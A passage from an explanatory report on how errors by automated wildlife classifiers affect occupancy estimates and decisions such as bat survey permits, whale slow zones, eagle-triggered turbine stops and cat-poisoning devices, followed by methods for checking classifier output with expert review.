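The studies also measured different things. Thornton's team and the Kenya and Nepal study looked largely at how occupancy changes with the environment, while the clearest failures in Spain were in the level of occupancy itself. False positives that are equally common everywhere raise the level but leave the direction of a habitat effect unchanged. The next table shows an invented species over ten visits, assuming that every visit detects it where it lives:

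| | Forest | Farmland |
|---|---|---|
| True occupancy | 40% | 10% |
| Apparent occupancy with a 1% false-positive chance per visit in both habitats | 46% | 19% |
| Apparent occupancy with a 5% false-positive chance per visit on farmland only | 40% | 46% |

In the second row, the species still clearly prefers forest, although the contrast is weaker. In the third, a look-alike lives only on farmland, and the species seems to slightly prefer farmland. Overall precision would not distinguish these cases, so a project should compare error rates between the habitats it wants to study.

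Fully automatic labels are therefore reasonable for finding the main habitat associations of common, distinctive mammals, preferably after a local test, but they are a poor basis for estimating how widespread a scarce species is.

### How a false trend arises

Improving a classifier can make a stable species appear to decline. Suppose a species occupies the same 20 of 100 sites every year, and a new classifier cuts the chance of a false positive at an empty site from 1% to 0.1% per visit. With ten visits a year to each site, apparent occupancy drops from 27.6% to 20.8%, as if the species had lost a quarter of its sites.

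A change in recall is less harmful if the occupancy model estimates the detection probability p separately for each year. The model can then adjust for the new classifier detecting the species on more visits. The ordinary model cannot adjust for false positives in this way, because it assumes there are none in any year.

Changes in habitat can have the same effect even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose loggers clear the forest around 40 of the empty sites, and domestic cats move in. If the classifier labels a domestic cat as a wildcat on 2% of visits to those sites, about seven of them will have at least one false wildcat record after ten visits each. The wildcat's apparent occupancy rises from 20% to 27%, so the species seems to benefit from logging.

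Even a constant error rate can make a species seem to move every year. In the example with a 1% false-positive chance, between seven and eight empty sites look occupied each year, mostly different ones each time. The species then seems to disappear from about seven sites a year and colonise about seven others. *Determining occurrence dynamics when false positives occur* extends the false-positive model to changes between years and applies it to the range of wolves, using reports from the public.

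Running the newest classifier on every year's pictures removes the jump caused by an update, but the classifier still makes more mistakes after the cats arrive. Correcting for this requires checking labels from every year and from both logged and unlogged sites, so that the analysis can use a separate false-positive rate for each.

### Correcting an estimate with a random sample

A project that only needs an overall share can often correct it without an occupancy model. Suppose an AI model reports a species in 30% of all clips. Experts listen to a random sample of the clips, without seeing the AI's answers. In that sample the AI reports the species in 31% of clips, but the experts hear it in only 25%. The AI's figure is therefore six percentage points too high in the sample, and the project subtracts the same amount from the figure for all clips:

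corrected share = 30% + (25% − 31%) = 24%

The AI reported the species slightly more often in the sample than in the whole collection, which suggests that the sample happened to include a few too many clips with the species. The correction adjusts for that, which simply using the experts' 25% would not do.

The gain depends on how often the AI and the experts agree. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 clips, both report the species in 24%, only the AI in 7%, and only the experts in 1%. The experts' figure alone has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. The corrected figure has a margin of about 1.7 points if the full collection is very large. To get the same margin without the AI, the experts would have to check about 2,450 clips.

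If the AI is inaccurate, the correction can make the estimate worse. Suppose the AI and the experts both report the species in only 11% of clips, the AI alone in 20% and the experts alone in 14%. The AI's total is still 31%, the experts' is still 25%, and the corrected figure is still 24%. But the corrected figure's margin of error is now about 3.6 points, which is larger than that of the experts' figure alone. The project can also adjust the experts' figure by only part of the difference between the AI's 30% and 31%, using a smaller part when the model is less accurate.

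This calculation is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023. Haucke and colleagues describe it as combining a small labelled sample with many AI predictions to get narrower confidence intervals. The method works for averages and some other quantities, such as the strength of the link between a species and temperature.

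The standard method requires a sample that represents the whole collection. Clips chosen for expert review because they had high scores, or because a program predicted they would be informative, cannot serve as that sample. If the 25% and 31% came from such clips, they would apply only to those clips and not to the whole survey. A project that uses targeted reviews to fit an occupancy model should therefore keep a separate random sample for this correction.

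Clips from the same night are also not independent. If one noisy insect causes 50 false positives in an evening, they provide little more information than a single false positive. The 1.7-point margin would then be too narrow, and the project should calculate it from the differences between whole nights or sites.

The corrected 24% is a share of clips and can differ from occupancy, the share of sites where the species is present, because one bird that sings all day can fill more clips than ten quiet birds at ten other sites. To correct occupancy directly, the experts would have to determine whether the species is present at each site in a random sample, which takes much more work than labelling single clips.

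An average correction for the whole survey can be wrong for individual parts of it. If the AI overestimates how common the species is by 12 percentage points in wetlands and not at all in forests, and half of the clips come from each, the average correction of six points is wrong in both habitats. The project needs a separate sample for each habitat or year it wants to compare.

For a rare species, the random sample may contain none of its calls, and the correction may then push the estimate to zero or below. In that case, it is more useful to check the AI's reports and count only the confirmed ones. This count is a minimum because it leaves out the calls that the AI missed.

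## Using identifications in permits, protection rules and automatic interventions

An estimate for a region combines thousands of identifications, so statistics can correct for some of the errors, but a building permit, a speed limit for ships or the emergency stop of a wind turbine may depend on a single identification. Someone then has to decide how probable the animal's presence must be before they act.

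### How sure to be before acting

Suppose p is the probability that the species is present, C1 is the cost of acting needlessly, and C2 is the cost of failing to act when the species is there. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C1 and not acting costs p × C2. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If missing an eagle is 50 times as bad as stopping a turbine needlessly, the turbine should stop whenever the probability of an eagle is above 1/51, or about 2%. For a device that poisons feral cats, a false alarm may be worse than a miss. If poisoning a native animal is 50 times as bad as letting a cat go, the device should fire only when the probability of a cat is above 50/51, or about 98%.

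With a threshold of 2%, the operator has to accept that many of the turbine stops may be unnecessary. Precision that is too low for a range map can still be good enough for deciding when to stop a turbine.

The rule needs a calibrated probability, because a raw score of 0.02 does not necessarily mean a 2% chance. The relative harm of a false alarm and a missed whale is harder to estimate, since people disagree about how to weigh shipping delays against a whale's death. The two errors also usually harm different parties, so whoever sets the threshold decides how the risk is divided between them.

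A third option is to have a person check the identification first. If a check costs R and is always right, it is worthwhile when R is less than both (1 − p) × C1, the expected cost of acting, and p × C2, the expected cost of not acting. For example, if a needless action costs 1, a missed animal costs 50 and a check costs 0.1, checking is the best choice when p is between 0.2% and 90%. That range covers most doubtful identifications, but checking only helps if the decision can wait.

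### Bats and forest clearance in the United States

Developers who want to clear forest in the eastern United States often work within the range of the Indiana bat, the northern long-eared bat or the tricolored bat. The first two are endangered, and the government has proposed listing the third. A developer can assume that the bats are present and agree on protective measures, or pay for a survey. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Range-wide Indiana Bat and Northern Long-Eared Bat Survey Guidelines* (2026) sets the rules for surveys, and the Service's local office decides what follows from the result.

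For an acoustic survey, surveyors put out detectors that record the bats' ultrasonic calls. Each block of up to 123 acres needs at least 10 detector-nights for the Indiana bat and 14 for the other two species. The Service chose these minimums to give 90% confidence in a negative result.

The surveyors then run all the recordings through an approved program. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Automated Acoustic Bat ID Software Programs* (2026) lists BCID, Kaleidoscope Pro and SonoBat as the approved programs in March 2026. Surveyors must name their program in advance and cannot switch later, so they can't try all three and report the result they prefer.

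If the program finds no file of a protected bat on a given night, nobody has to look at that night's recordings. If it finds even one, the developer can accept that the bat is present or have an expert examine the calls. The expert starts with the flagged files and, if none is convincing, checks all the others in the right pitch range. The Service prefers experts to accept the program's answer unless they can clearly explain why the call could not belong to the protected species.

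### The statistical test that missed rare bats

A single flagged file counted for less under an earlier version of the rules, which Solick, Hopp and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automated echolocation classifiers vary in accuracy for northeastern U.S. bat species*. Under that version, a statistical test decided whether the search continued. The test compares the number of files labelled as a species with the number expected from misidentifying other bats.

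Suppose a program mislabels 3% of red bat calls as northern long-eared bat, and one night's recordings include 100 red bat files. About three of them will get the wrong name. If four files carry the endangered bat's name, that is weak evidence, because mistakes alone produce four or more on 35% of such nights. The count has to reach seven before mistakes become an unlikely explanation, with a probability of 3%. (The real test considers all the local species at once.)

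Under the earlier rules, a p-value of 0.05 or less led to an expert review or a netting survey, and a higher value ended the search. This protected developers from false positives, but a bat that passed the detector three times in a night could easily be missed.

In *Maximum likelihood estimators are ineffective for acoustic detection of rare bat species*, Hopp, Solick and colleagues (2025) measured how many recordings the test needs to confirm a species. For each of two identification programs, they combined recordings of known bats into 5,625 simulated nights, using only recordings that the program had identified correctly. Even then, the test needed about 8 to 10 recordings a night to confirm an Indiana or northern long-eared bat. If a program recognised only half of a bat's calls, about twice as many recordings would be needed.

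Few sites can supply that many. At Fort Drum, an army base in New York, the northern long-eared bat made up about 0.3% of calls after white-nose syndrome, a fungal disease, reduced bat populations. At that rate, even a busy night with 475 files would include only one or two from this species.

The Service's tests also showed that the p-value is unreliable when a rare bat appears in fewer than 15 files a night. Under its current guidelines, surveyors should disregard a non-significant result if the program has flagged any file. That change probably prevents many false negatives, but nobody seems to have counted the sites that surveyors wrongly cleared under the old rule.

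### How often the bat programs are wrong

Solick and colleagues tested the three programs on 1,500 recordings, 380 of which contained only noise. They knew the species in the others because someone had either caught and released the bat or recognised it in a spotlight. This is much better ground truth than an expert's opinion of the sound. The table gives the recall and precision for single files.

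| | BCID | Kaleidoscope Pro | SonoBat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern long-eared bat, recall | 1% | 52% | 38% |
| Northern long-eared bat, precision | 9% | 46% | 74% |
| Indiana bat, recall | 9% | 19% | 41% |
| Indiana bat, precision | 6% | 5% | 27% |
| Tricolored bat, recall | 68% | 91% | 97% |
| Tricolored bat, precision | 98% | 92% | 98% |

All three programs did well on the tricolored bat, which has a distinctive call, and poorly on the two endangered species, whose calls resemble those of their relatives. The Service has since approved newer versions of Kaleidoscope Pro and SonoBat, which may do better. The test may also have underestimated BCID's accuracy, because BCID works only on a simplified type of recording and the researchers had to convert their files. But the recordings were clean, and Solick and colleagues expect lower accuracy in ordinary fieldwork.

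Low recall for single files matters less now that one flagged file is enough for an expert to review the night's files. If a bat passes five times and the errors are independent, Kaleidoscope Pro has a 97% chance of flagging at least one file for the northern long-eared bat and a 65% chance for the Indiana bat. If the program flags nothing, no expert looks at the files and the bat goes undetected.

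The programs also disagree with one another. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (Nocera, Ford and colleagues, 2019) compared them on recordings made over 15 years at Fort Drum. Agreement on single files was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.2 to 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The programs agreed 40% to 90% of the time on whether a species was present at a site on a given night. The answer can affect when foresters may fell trees, where land managers may burn undergrowth and how soldiers may train.

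### Three sites with a bat that was not there

Roby and Jordan (2024), in *Importance of Manually Vetting Acoustic Bat Call Files*, tested the risk of false positives at 12 sites in eastern North Carolina. They chose sites that were outside the northern long-eared bat's known range but home to a common relative, the southeastern myotis. Over five nights, they recorded bats and caught them in nets.

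Kaleidoscope Pro labelled 201 files as northern long-eared bat, and the statistical test indicated that the species was present at three of the 12 sites. An expert examined all 201 files and accepted none of the identifications. They attributed 136 files to eastern red bats and 47 to southeastern myotis, and the other 18 were too poor to identify. The nets caught 94 bats of seven species, but no northern long-eared bats.

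Roby and Jordan point out that expert review can also be wrong, but here the species' range, the netting results and the expert review all supported the same conclusion. Without the review, a developer would have had to treat a quarter of the sites as endangered bat habitat. Review would have been even more important under the current rule, because the program flagged at least one file at every site.

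No building project depended on this experiment. In a real project, the developer would have paid for the mistake and might have kept paying, because the Service does not let developers reverse a positive result with more standard surveys, and a netting survey cannot refute an acoustic one. A negative result stands for at least five years unless new information turns up, and if it is wrong, the bats may lose their roosts in that time.

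The expert who can reject a detection as a false positive often works for the developer, who benefits from the rejection. The Service therefore asks for the expert's résumé and a justification for every rejected result, and can demand the original recordings. These safeguards do little when the program misses a species and flags nothing that night for the expert to review.

### Right whales and ship speeds

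About 384 North Atlantic right whales remain, according to a letter from the Marine Mammal Commission (2026), an independent US agency. Ships kill some of them, and the population can recover only if all human causes together kill fewer than one whale a year. When ships slow to 10 knots, collisions are rarer and less deadly.

The United States has two kinds of slow zone for North Atlantic right whales. In the first, most vessels of at least 65 feet must travel at 10 knots or less in fixed areas during fixed seasons, whether or not anyone has detected a whale. In the second, NOAA Fisheries asks ships to slow down or avoid an area for 15 days after observers see right whales or an instrument picks up their calls, according to the agency's *Reducing Vessel Strikes to North Atlantic Right Whales*. Since 2020, a single acoustic detection has been enough to trigger a request, but compliance is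 voluntary.

An instrument on a buoy or underwater glider picks up the whales' calls. *Slocum Gliders Provide Accurate Near Real-Time Estimates of Baleen Whale Presence* (Baumgartner, Bonnell and colleagues, 2020) describes the glider version. The software traces the pitch of each tonal sound over time and compares the trace with a library of calls. A right whale's typical call rises from about 100 to 300 hertz. Every two hours the glider surfaces and sends the traces to shore by satellite, because the full recordings would be too much data to send.

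An analyst then looks at 15 minutes of traces at a time and marks each species as "detected", "possibly detected" or "not detected". The analyst considers each trace's shape and loudness, the software's label, and the sounds before and after the trace. The check delays a warning, but a delay of a few hours is usually acceptable for a zone that lasts 15 days.

Baumgartner and colleagues tested the system on two glider missions of almost four months each in the Gulf of Maine. After the gliders returned, an experienced analyst reviewed the full recordings. On a daily scale, the system had made no false detections of the four whale species tested, but it had missed 17% to 24% of the days on which a species was recorded.

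In an earlier test without human review, the software had a false detection rate of 4% for right whales and missed 26% of the 15-minute periods that contained their calls. For humpback whales, the false detection rate was 23%. The two tests used different time scales, so comparing them does not show exactly how much the analyst improves the results. Human review seems to remove false positives, but many misses remain.

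The test also leaves out silent whales, because the recordings were the ground truth. According to the Marine Mammal Commission, preliminary data suggest that listening for whales works less well in the southeastern United States and off the Mid-Atlantic coast than farther north.

On January 20, 2026, a buoy near Savannah, Georgia, picked up two right whale calls, its first after two years in the water. Mark Baumgartner of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution could see each call as a small upward stroke on a graph. NOAA soon announced a voluntary slow zone in response, according to Saving Seafood's *The race to respond to right whales, via buoys* (2026). The buoy may have detected no right whales earlier because none came, because they were silent or because the system missed them.

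If such a detection is false, a ship that slows from 15 knots to 10 over 40 nautical miles loses 80 minutes. If the system misses a whale, a ship is more likely to hit it. Because so few whales are left, the decision rule favours acting on weak evidence.

The bigger problem is that a correct detection often changes little. The Marine Mammal Commission reports that 81% of vessels complied with mandatory seasonal speed limits in 2018–2019, but only a small portion slowed down in voluntary zones. Suppose the system detects whales on 80% of days and 10% of ships respond. Ships would then slow down in 8% of their encounters with whales. Perfect detection would raise that to 10%, while raising compliance to 81% without improving detection would raise it to 65%.

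The National Marine Fisheries Service (2026) is considering replacing the seasonal speed limits with other management areas and technology that helps ships avoid whales. That could make detection errors much more dangerous. The seasonal limits slow every large ship whether or not a whale is detected. If ships slowed down only after a detection, a missed whale would be unprotected.

The Marine Mammal Commission considers the replacement premature. It cites a review that found no detection technology ready for routine use by individual ships to avoid whales in real time. A large cruise ship at normal speed, for example, can't take effective action if it detects a whale less than 1,000 metres ahead. The Commission wants the agency to measure what crews do after a warning and how much each technology reduces collisions, not just how well it detects whales.

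### Eagles and wind turbines

At a wind farm, a bird can reach the blades before anyone can check an identification. IdentiFlight, a commercial system, uses cameras to look for eagles and automatically stops a turbine when an eagle is at risk of hitting it. The wind farm loses electricity generation with every false positive, and the blades can kill an eagle that the system misses.

Under this decision rule, such a system can be useful even with many false positives. Suppose 100 eagles and 1,000 other large birds fly past, and the system recognises 95 of the eagles but also labels 250 of the other birds as eagles. Only 28% of its eagle reports are correct, but that is far above the 2% threshold, so it is right to stop the turbines for every eagle report. Of the 755 birds it labels as something else, five (0.7%) are eagles. That is below the threshold, so it is right to let the turbines run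 for those birds.

These invented error rates don't measure how many eagles the system saves. A turbine may stop too late even after a correct identification, so researchers have to count dead birds. McClure and colleagues did this in 2021 at Top of the World, a Wyoming wind farm with IdentiFlight, and at Campbell Hill, a wind farm 15 kilometres away without it. The Wildlife Society reports that their main result was an 82% reduction in eagle deaths, with about two a year at Top of the World compared with seven at Campbell Hill.

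The 82% reduction depends heavily on what happened at Campbell Hill. After the installation, deaths fell by 63% at Top of the World and rose by 113% at Campbell Hill. The study assumes that without the system, deaths would have risen equally at Top of the World, to 213% of their earlier level. They were actually 37% of that earlier level, which is about 82% lower than the assumed figure. If the rise at Campbell Hill had local causes, the best estimate is closer to 63%.

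Chance can also have a large effect on such small numbers. At a site where five eagles die in an average year, about one year in eight will have two or fewer deaths, and about one in eight will have eight or more. The counts are also estimates, because scavengers eat some carcasses before anyone finds them.

McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with newer data and more robust methods after receiving suggestions about it. In *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment*, they estimated that eagle deaths had fallen by 4.91 more a year at Top of the World than at Campbell Hill. The interval ran from a relative increase of 0.27 deaths a year to a relative fall of 11.27, so it just includes no effect. They put the probability of a relative fall at 97%.

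That is the probability that deaths fell relative to Campbell Hill, not that IdentiFlight was the cause. With only one wind farm using IdentiFlight and one without it, any other change at either site, such as in the number of eagles, would look like an effect of the system. Manuela Huso and Daniel Dalthorp reanalysed the data in 2023 and found little evidence of a reduction.

The system may well save eagles, but this comparison is too weak to show how many. McClure and colleagues call for studies at other sites and with other species. Switching the system on and off at random at many wind farms would be a stronger test, although an operator may reasonably refuse to switch it off while eagles are nearby.

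Although the evidence that the system works is weak, the decision rule may still favour using it. If a wind farm's owner and the regulator agree that saving one eagle justifies many needless turbine stops, they can use the system without 95% confidence that it works. But they need a realistic estimate of its benefit before using that benefit to offset the deaths that another wind farm is expected to cause.

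### Devices that poison feral cats

In Australia, the Felixer takes an even less reversible action without a person's involvement: it poisons animals it classifies as cats. It stands beside a track and uses laser sensors to classify passing animals by their outline and movement. When it detects a cat, it squirts a poisonous gel onto the animal's fur, and the cat swallows the poison when it grooms itself. The device also photographs passing animals, and land managers can run it in a photo-only mode that records its decisions without firing.

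Photo-only mode allows a local test before any animal is at risk, but the test has to be large. If 100 native quolls pass and the device would not have fired at any of them, its true error rate for quolls could still be as high as 3%. After 1,000 passes without an error, the upper limit falls to about 0.3%.

Even with a low error rate per pass, the risk to an animal grows as it passes the device repeatedly. If the device fires at one quoll pass in 200 and a quoll passes 20 times in a season, that quoll has about a 10% chance of being hit. Managers should consider this seasonal risk to each animal as well as the error rate per pass. Tests on common wallabies reveal little about the risk to quolls, because wallabies look much less like cats than quolls do.

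The harm from an error also varies by region. The poison, sodium fluoroacetate (1080), occurs naturally in some plants of Western Australia. Many native animals there have a high tolerance to it, while their relatives in eastern Australia are more sensitive. The same device with the same error rate may therefore be acceptable in one reserve but not in another.

### How one record affects other places

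A record can affect decisions well beyond its location. Under the Fish and Wildlife Service's bat guidelines, a summer record of an Indiana bat establishes the species' presence for projects within a radius of 2.5 miles, which covers almost 20 square miles. The other two bats have a radius of 1.5 miles, which covers about 7 square miles.

Developers inside the circle generally cannot do their own survey to show that the bat is absent, although the Service makes exceptions for some small projects near older records. If the original record was a false positive that nobody reviewed, neighbours who never saw the recording may have to pay to protect a bat that is not there.

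Developers with small projects between 2.5 and 5 miles from an Indiana bat record may survey for the bat. A negative result clears only the surveyed area. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service continues to assume the bat is present in the rest of the zone until further negative surveys or newly found roosts justify a change. One accepted file can therefore affect planning for many years.

Researchers also use records in international assessments, downloading them from databases such as GBIF and mapping them to judge how threatened a species is. One of the Red List's measures is the extent of occurrence, the area inside the shortest boundary that encloses all the places where a species is known to live. A species can qualify as Endangered if its extent is below 5,000 square kilometres, or as Vulnerable if it is below 20,000, provided other conditions such as a continuing decline also apply.

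In an invented example, a frog lives only within a 60 by 60 kilometre square, an area of 3,600 square kilometres. A classifier then mistakes the call of another frog species, recorded 200 kilometres east of the square, for this frog's call. Extending the boundary to that point adds a triangle of 6,000 square kilometres. The total of 9,600 square kilometres is too large for Endangered under this measure, although the frog's actual range has not changed.

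Red List assessors can prevent this by checking isolated records, and a record 200 kilometres from all the others should attract their attention. A false record just outside the known range is harder to spot but changes the area less. The greater danger is probably a classifier that makes the same mistake everywhere and produces many of these plausible false records.

### Which harms have evidence behind them

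Researchers have documented many wrong identifications, but far fewer cases in which one caused harm:

| Possible harm | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A bat program reports an endangered species at sites where it probably does not live | Documented in the field, but no project was at stake |
| A statistical test fails to confirm a rare bat that is present | Simulated by Hopp and colleagues, and found in the Service's own software tests |
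| Ships fail to slow down after a correct whale detection | Documented |
| Eagles die at a wind farm with automatic detection | Documented, but the death counts do not show whether the cameras missed them or the turbines stopped too late |
| Developers clear forest because a program missed the bats | Feared, with no traced case |
| A false record changes a species' Red List category | Feared, with no traced case |

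None of the studies or official documents on these cases describes an agency reversing a permit, protection measure or Red List category because an AI model misidentified an animal. The nearest example is the Fish and Wildlife Service's new rule for flagged bat files, which corrects a weakness in the method, not a particular decision.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because a false negative usually leaves nothing to investigate. If a program misses the bats in a wood and the developer fells the trees, a later survey will find no bats, just as the first did.

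False positives can also be hard to trace. Once an expert or an agency has accepted a record, the file may list the species without mentioning that a program suggested it. If someone later finds the mistake, it looks like the expert's. Agencies also combine acoustic records with habitat maps, older sightings and legal considerations, so they can rarely say whether a decision would have been different without a particular identification.

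Few people have a reason to check whether an identification is right. A developer with a negative result has nothing to gain from a second opinion, and one with a false positive may find it cheaper to protect the supposed habitat than to contest the result. Surveyors have to keep their original bat recordings for five years, which is also the minimum period for which a negative result stands. By the time the site is due for another survey, they may have deleted the recordings that could show whether the first result was right.

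## Checking a system when few correct answers are known

Projects use classifiers when they don't have the correct name for every picture. Experts can check only a small share of the output, and they also make mistakes. A checked sample can still give a useful range for the system's error rate if the project chooses the files carefully and allows for the experts' errors.

### What a sample without errors proves

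Suppose an expert checks 60 random images labelled "fox" and finds a fox in all of them. If 5% of the fox labels in the whole collection were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). The true error rate is therefore unlikely to be above 5%, but it could easily be 2% or 3%. Statisticians call this limit the upper 95% bound. For a sample without errors, it is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels checked.

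| Random files checked | Upper bound if the expert finds no errors | Upper bound if the expert finds one error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

The size of the collection hardly affects these bounds, so 300 checks are about as informative for ten million images as for 30,000. But the checked files have to be independent, so three frames from one burst count as little more than one check.

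### Searching the "empty" images

Checking the fox labels measures precision but not recall, because the missed foxes are in images with other labels, most often "empty".

Suppose the model labels a million images as empty, and the expert checks 300 of them at random without finding an animal. The upper bound on the share that contain animals is 1%, so the model could have missed animals in up to about 10,000 images. If it correctly reported animals in 5,000 other images, its recall could be between 33% and 100%. To lower the limit to 500 missed images, the expert would have to check about 6,000 and find no animals. That would take a little over five hours at 3.2 seconds an image, and it would show that recall was at least 91%.

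The expert will often find a few animals. Finding three in a sample of 300 would suggest 10,000 missed images, but the 95% interval would be about 2,000 to 29,000.

Many projects never check the data that their system scored low. In *Divergent responses of native predators to severe wildfire and biological invasion*, a study of forest owls, people reviewed at least 200 hours of sound per species each year, chosen at random from the hours in which BirdNET had given the species a score of at least 0.1. This is a good way to choose a threshold with few false positives, which was its purpose, but it cannot reveal owls that called in hours when every score was below 0.1.

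### How much experts disagree

The calculations so far assume that the expert is always right. In *Measuring agreement among experts in classifying camera images of similar species*, Gooliaff and Hodges (2018) tested this assumption for bobcats and Canada lynx. The two cats look alike, but the lynx is a threatened species in the United States outside Alaska, while hunters may legally kill bobcats. The researchers showed 259 sharp photographs to 27 biologists with experience of one or both species.

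All 27 experts chose the same species for only 24% of the photographs. For 39%, at least one expert answered "bobcat" and at least one answered "lynx". Fleiss' kappa, which is on the same scale as the kappa for the bat programs, was 0.64 overall and only 0.36 for a set of pictures taken in summer, when the lynx's coat is browner. The experts labelled one set of 40 photographs again after ten weeks and changed an average of seven answers.

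Much of the disagreement came from the photographs. Eight biologists in Prince George, British Columbia, split four to four over one photograph of a cat. When the 27 experts saw another photograph of the same cat, 26 called it a bobcat and one answered "unknown". *What is the ground truth?* (2021) similarly found that low agreement on sound labels comes partly from the difficulty of the task rather than from unreliable people.

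Thornton, King and colleagues (2019), in *Reassessing the success of experts and nonexperts*, objected that a camera trap normally takes several frames and that some of the experts may never have learned which features to look for. They gave 56 students a 15-minute lecture and a booklet, then showed them bursts of three to five summer pictures. Kappa was 0.87, and 97% of the students' answers matched the researchers'.

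Bursts and training clearly help, but the students' result measures agreement with three people who had no DNA to confirm their labels. Students who learn the same rules will make the same mistakes if a rule is wrong. *Linking camera‐trap data to taxonomy* lists this study among those that did not question the experts' identifications. It also cites work by Meek and colleagues in which experts correctly identified only 44.5% of small and medium-sized mammals where similar species lived together.

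Gooliaff and Hodges recommend consulting at least five experts on look-alike species, which Thornton and colleagues call impractical. The gain from using five experts is modest, because a single expert agreed with the majority of all 27 on 87% of the photographs, and a panel of five did so on just over 90%. Gooliaff and Hodges (2019) replied to the students' study in *Error rates in wildlife image classification*, maintaining that look-alikes sharing an area still need extra precautions. One trained person with a full burst of photographs is probably enough for most lynx records, but not for a single blurred frame that would extend the range of a threatened animal.

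People agree more when the question is easier. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, calculated a kappa of 0.886 for agreement among Snapshot Serengeti volunteers. They also cite a test in which the volunteers matched experts' labels 96% of the time.

*Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (2024) reports average agreement of about 85% among experts labelling bird sounds on the Finnish website Kerttu, counting only species that at least one of them reported. According to the paper, false positives should be very rare, so most disagreements probably involve birds that one expert heard and another missed.

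In *Bird species detection by an observer and an autonomous sound recorder*, a second observer reanalysed 20 recordings and did not find a significantly different number of species. This is weak evidence that the observers agreed on which species were present, because two people can each list ten species and have only eight in common.

Researchers can count errors directly in simulated surveys because the correct answers are known. In *Dependent double‐observer method reduces false‐positive errors in auditory avian survey data*, 9.5% of detections by self-described experts working alone were false, compared with 49.1% for novices. When observers worked in pairs and the second knew the first one's answers, the rates fell to 3.2% for experts and 39.1% for novices. Conferring can therefore improve a label, but the two answers can then no longer be used to measure how often each person is wrong.

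### How a checker's errors distort the result

Suppose a model chooses between two species and is right 98% of the time. A checker reviews 1,000 of its answers and is wrong on 5% of images, with errors independent of the model's.

| | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 931 | 49 |
| Model wrong | 19 | 1 |

The checker agrees with the model on 932 images, including the one that both get wrong, so the model appears to be 93% accurate. The model's apparent error rate is more than three times its true rate, and the checker's mistakes caused 49 of the 68 disagreements.

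If the project knows the checker's error rate, e, it can correct the figure:

true accuracy = (apparent accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

Here the formula gives (0.932 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 98%. It fails when the model and the checker get the same images wrong. Suppose the model errs on 10% of images, and the checker's errors, 5% of all images, all fall among them. The model then appears to be 95% accurate, and the formula raises this to 100%, although its true accuracy is 90%.

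Small errors by human checkers matter most when they are looking for animals the system missed. If a checker sees a nonexistent animal in one of every 200 empty images, a sample of 300 will contain one or two of these mistakes, and the estimate for a million images will include about 5,000 false animals. A second person should therefore look at every animal the first one finds. If checkers also notice only 80% of the animals present, a sample of 300 with no finds could still leave up to about 12,400 images with missed animals in the million, instead of 10,000.

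### Labelling without seeing other answers

Blind double labelling can estimate the checkers' error rate. Two people label the same random files without seeing each other's labels or the AI's. If each independently mislabels 5% of the files and there are only two possible labels, they will disagree on 9.5%. A project that measures 9.5% disagreement can therefore infer a 5% error rate under the same assumptions.

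A third person then settles the disagreements. That person should also review some of the files the first two agreed on, since a look-alike may have misled both.

It also helps to mix in files with known answers. The bat researchers had recordings of animals that someone had caught first. Gooliaff and Hodges had 102 photographs from places where probably only one of the two cats lives, and about 4% of the experts' identifications of those photographs were wrong. Giving each checker a few of the same files again weeks later shows how consistent they are.

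An AI model can help find experts' mistakes. In the Spanish study of rabbits and other mammals, Santoro and colleagues had experts recheck 1,357 images that the experts had labelled as empty but MegaDetector had not. The experts changed 370 labels. Such a review improves the labels with little work, but it misses errors that the model also made. If it covers disagreements in only one direction, it also tends to make the model look better, because the experts correct the mistakes that counted against the model and leave those that counted in its favour.

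### Whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

Bondi and colleagues tested what happens when labelling is not blind. They asked 198 people whether 80 camera-trap pictures contained an animal. The model's confidence had been low for every picture, and it was wrong on half. Some pictures came with the model's answer, some with a note that the model had deferred to a human, some with both and some with neither.

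When the model was wrong about a picture, people who saw only its answer were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions and 50% for guessing. When the model was right, seeing its answer raised accuracy by only about five points compared with no information, so showing the answer did more harm than good. People were most accurate, at 61.9%, when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it had answered. Bondi and colleagues suggest that being told this made them concentrate harder.

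These pictures were unusually hard, and most of the participants were not specialists. An easier test gave a different result. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 342 people to tell two species of sparrow apart. People were right 73% of the time without help and 79% of the time when shown the label from a model that was right on 80% of the pictures. That difference could be due to chance, and people would have scored 80% if they had copied the label every time.

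Other participants also saw which features the model had detected, such as a striped chest, and were right 82% of the time. Showing reasons may help people reject a wrong label, but the best evidence for that comes from a parallel test with fraudulent emails. In that test, people who saw only a wrong label were right 55% of the time, and those who also saw the reasons were right 68% of the time. Bogani and colleagues found no such clear difference for the sparrows.

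Reviewers' attitudes towards AI also matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected tables of emissions data that an AI model had already filled in. Those who liked AI left more of its errors in place. Sceptics changed more entries that were already correct, but were more accurate overall.

Suggestions can still save time in routine work. Clarfeld, Sirén and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating a tandem human-machine approach to labelling of wildlife*, found that boxes drawn by MegaDetector sped up labelling, although wrong boxes could make it slower than working without any boxes. The sample used to measure the error rate still has to be labelled blind. Even a folder named "fox" can give an answer away, so labellers need to receive the sample unsorted and with neutral file names.

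### Choosing which files to check

Random checks waste effort when most of the output is easy. A project can check doubtful files more heavily, as long as it weights the results afterwards. In this invented example, an expert checks 500 low-scoring and 500 high-scoring images:

| | Images in the collection | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 20,000 | 500 | 100 | 4,000 |
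| High scores | 980,000 | 500 | 5 | 9,800 |

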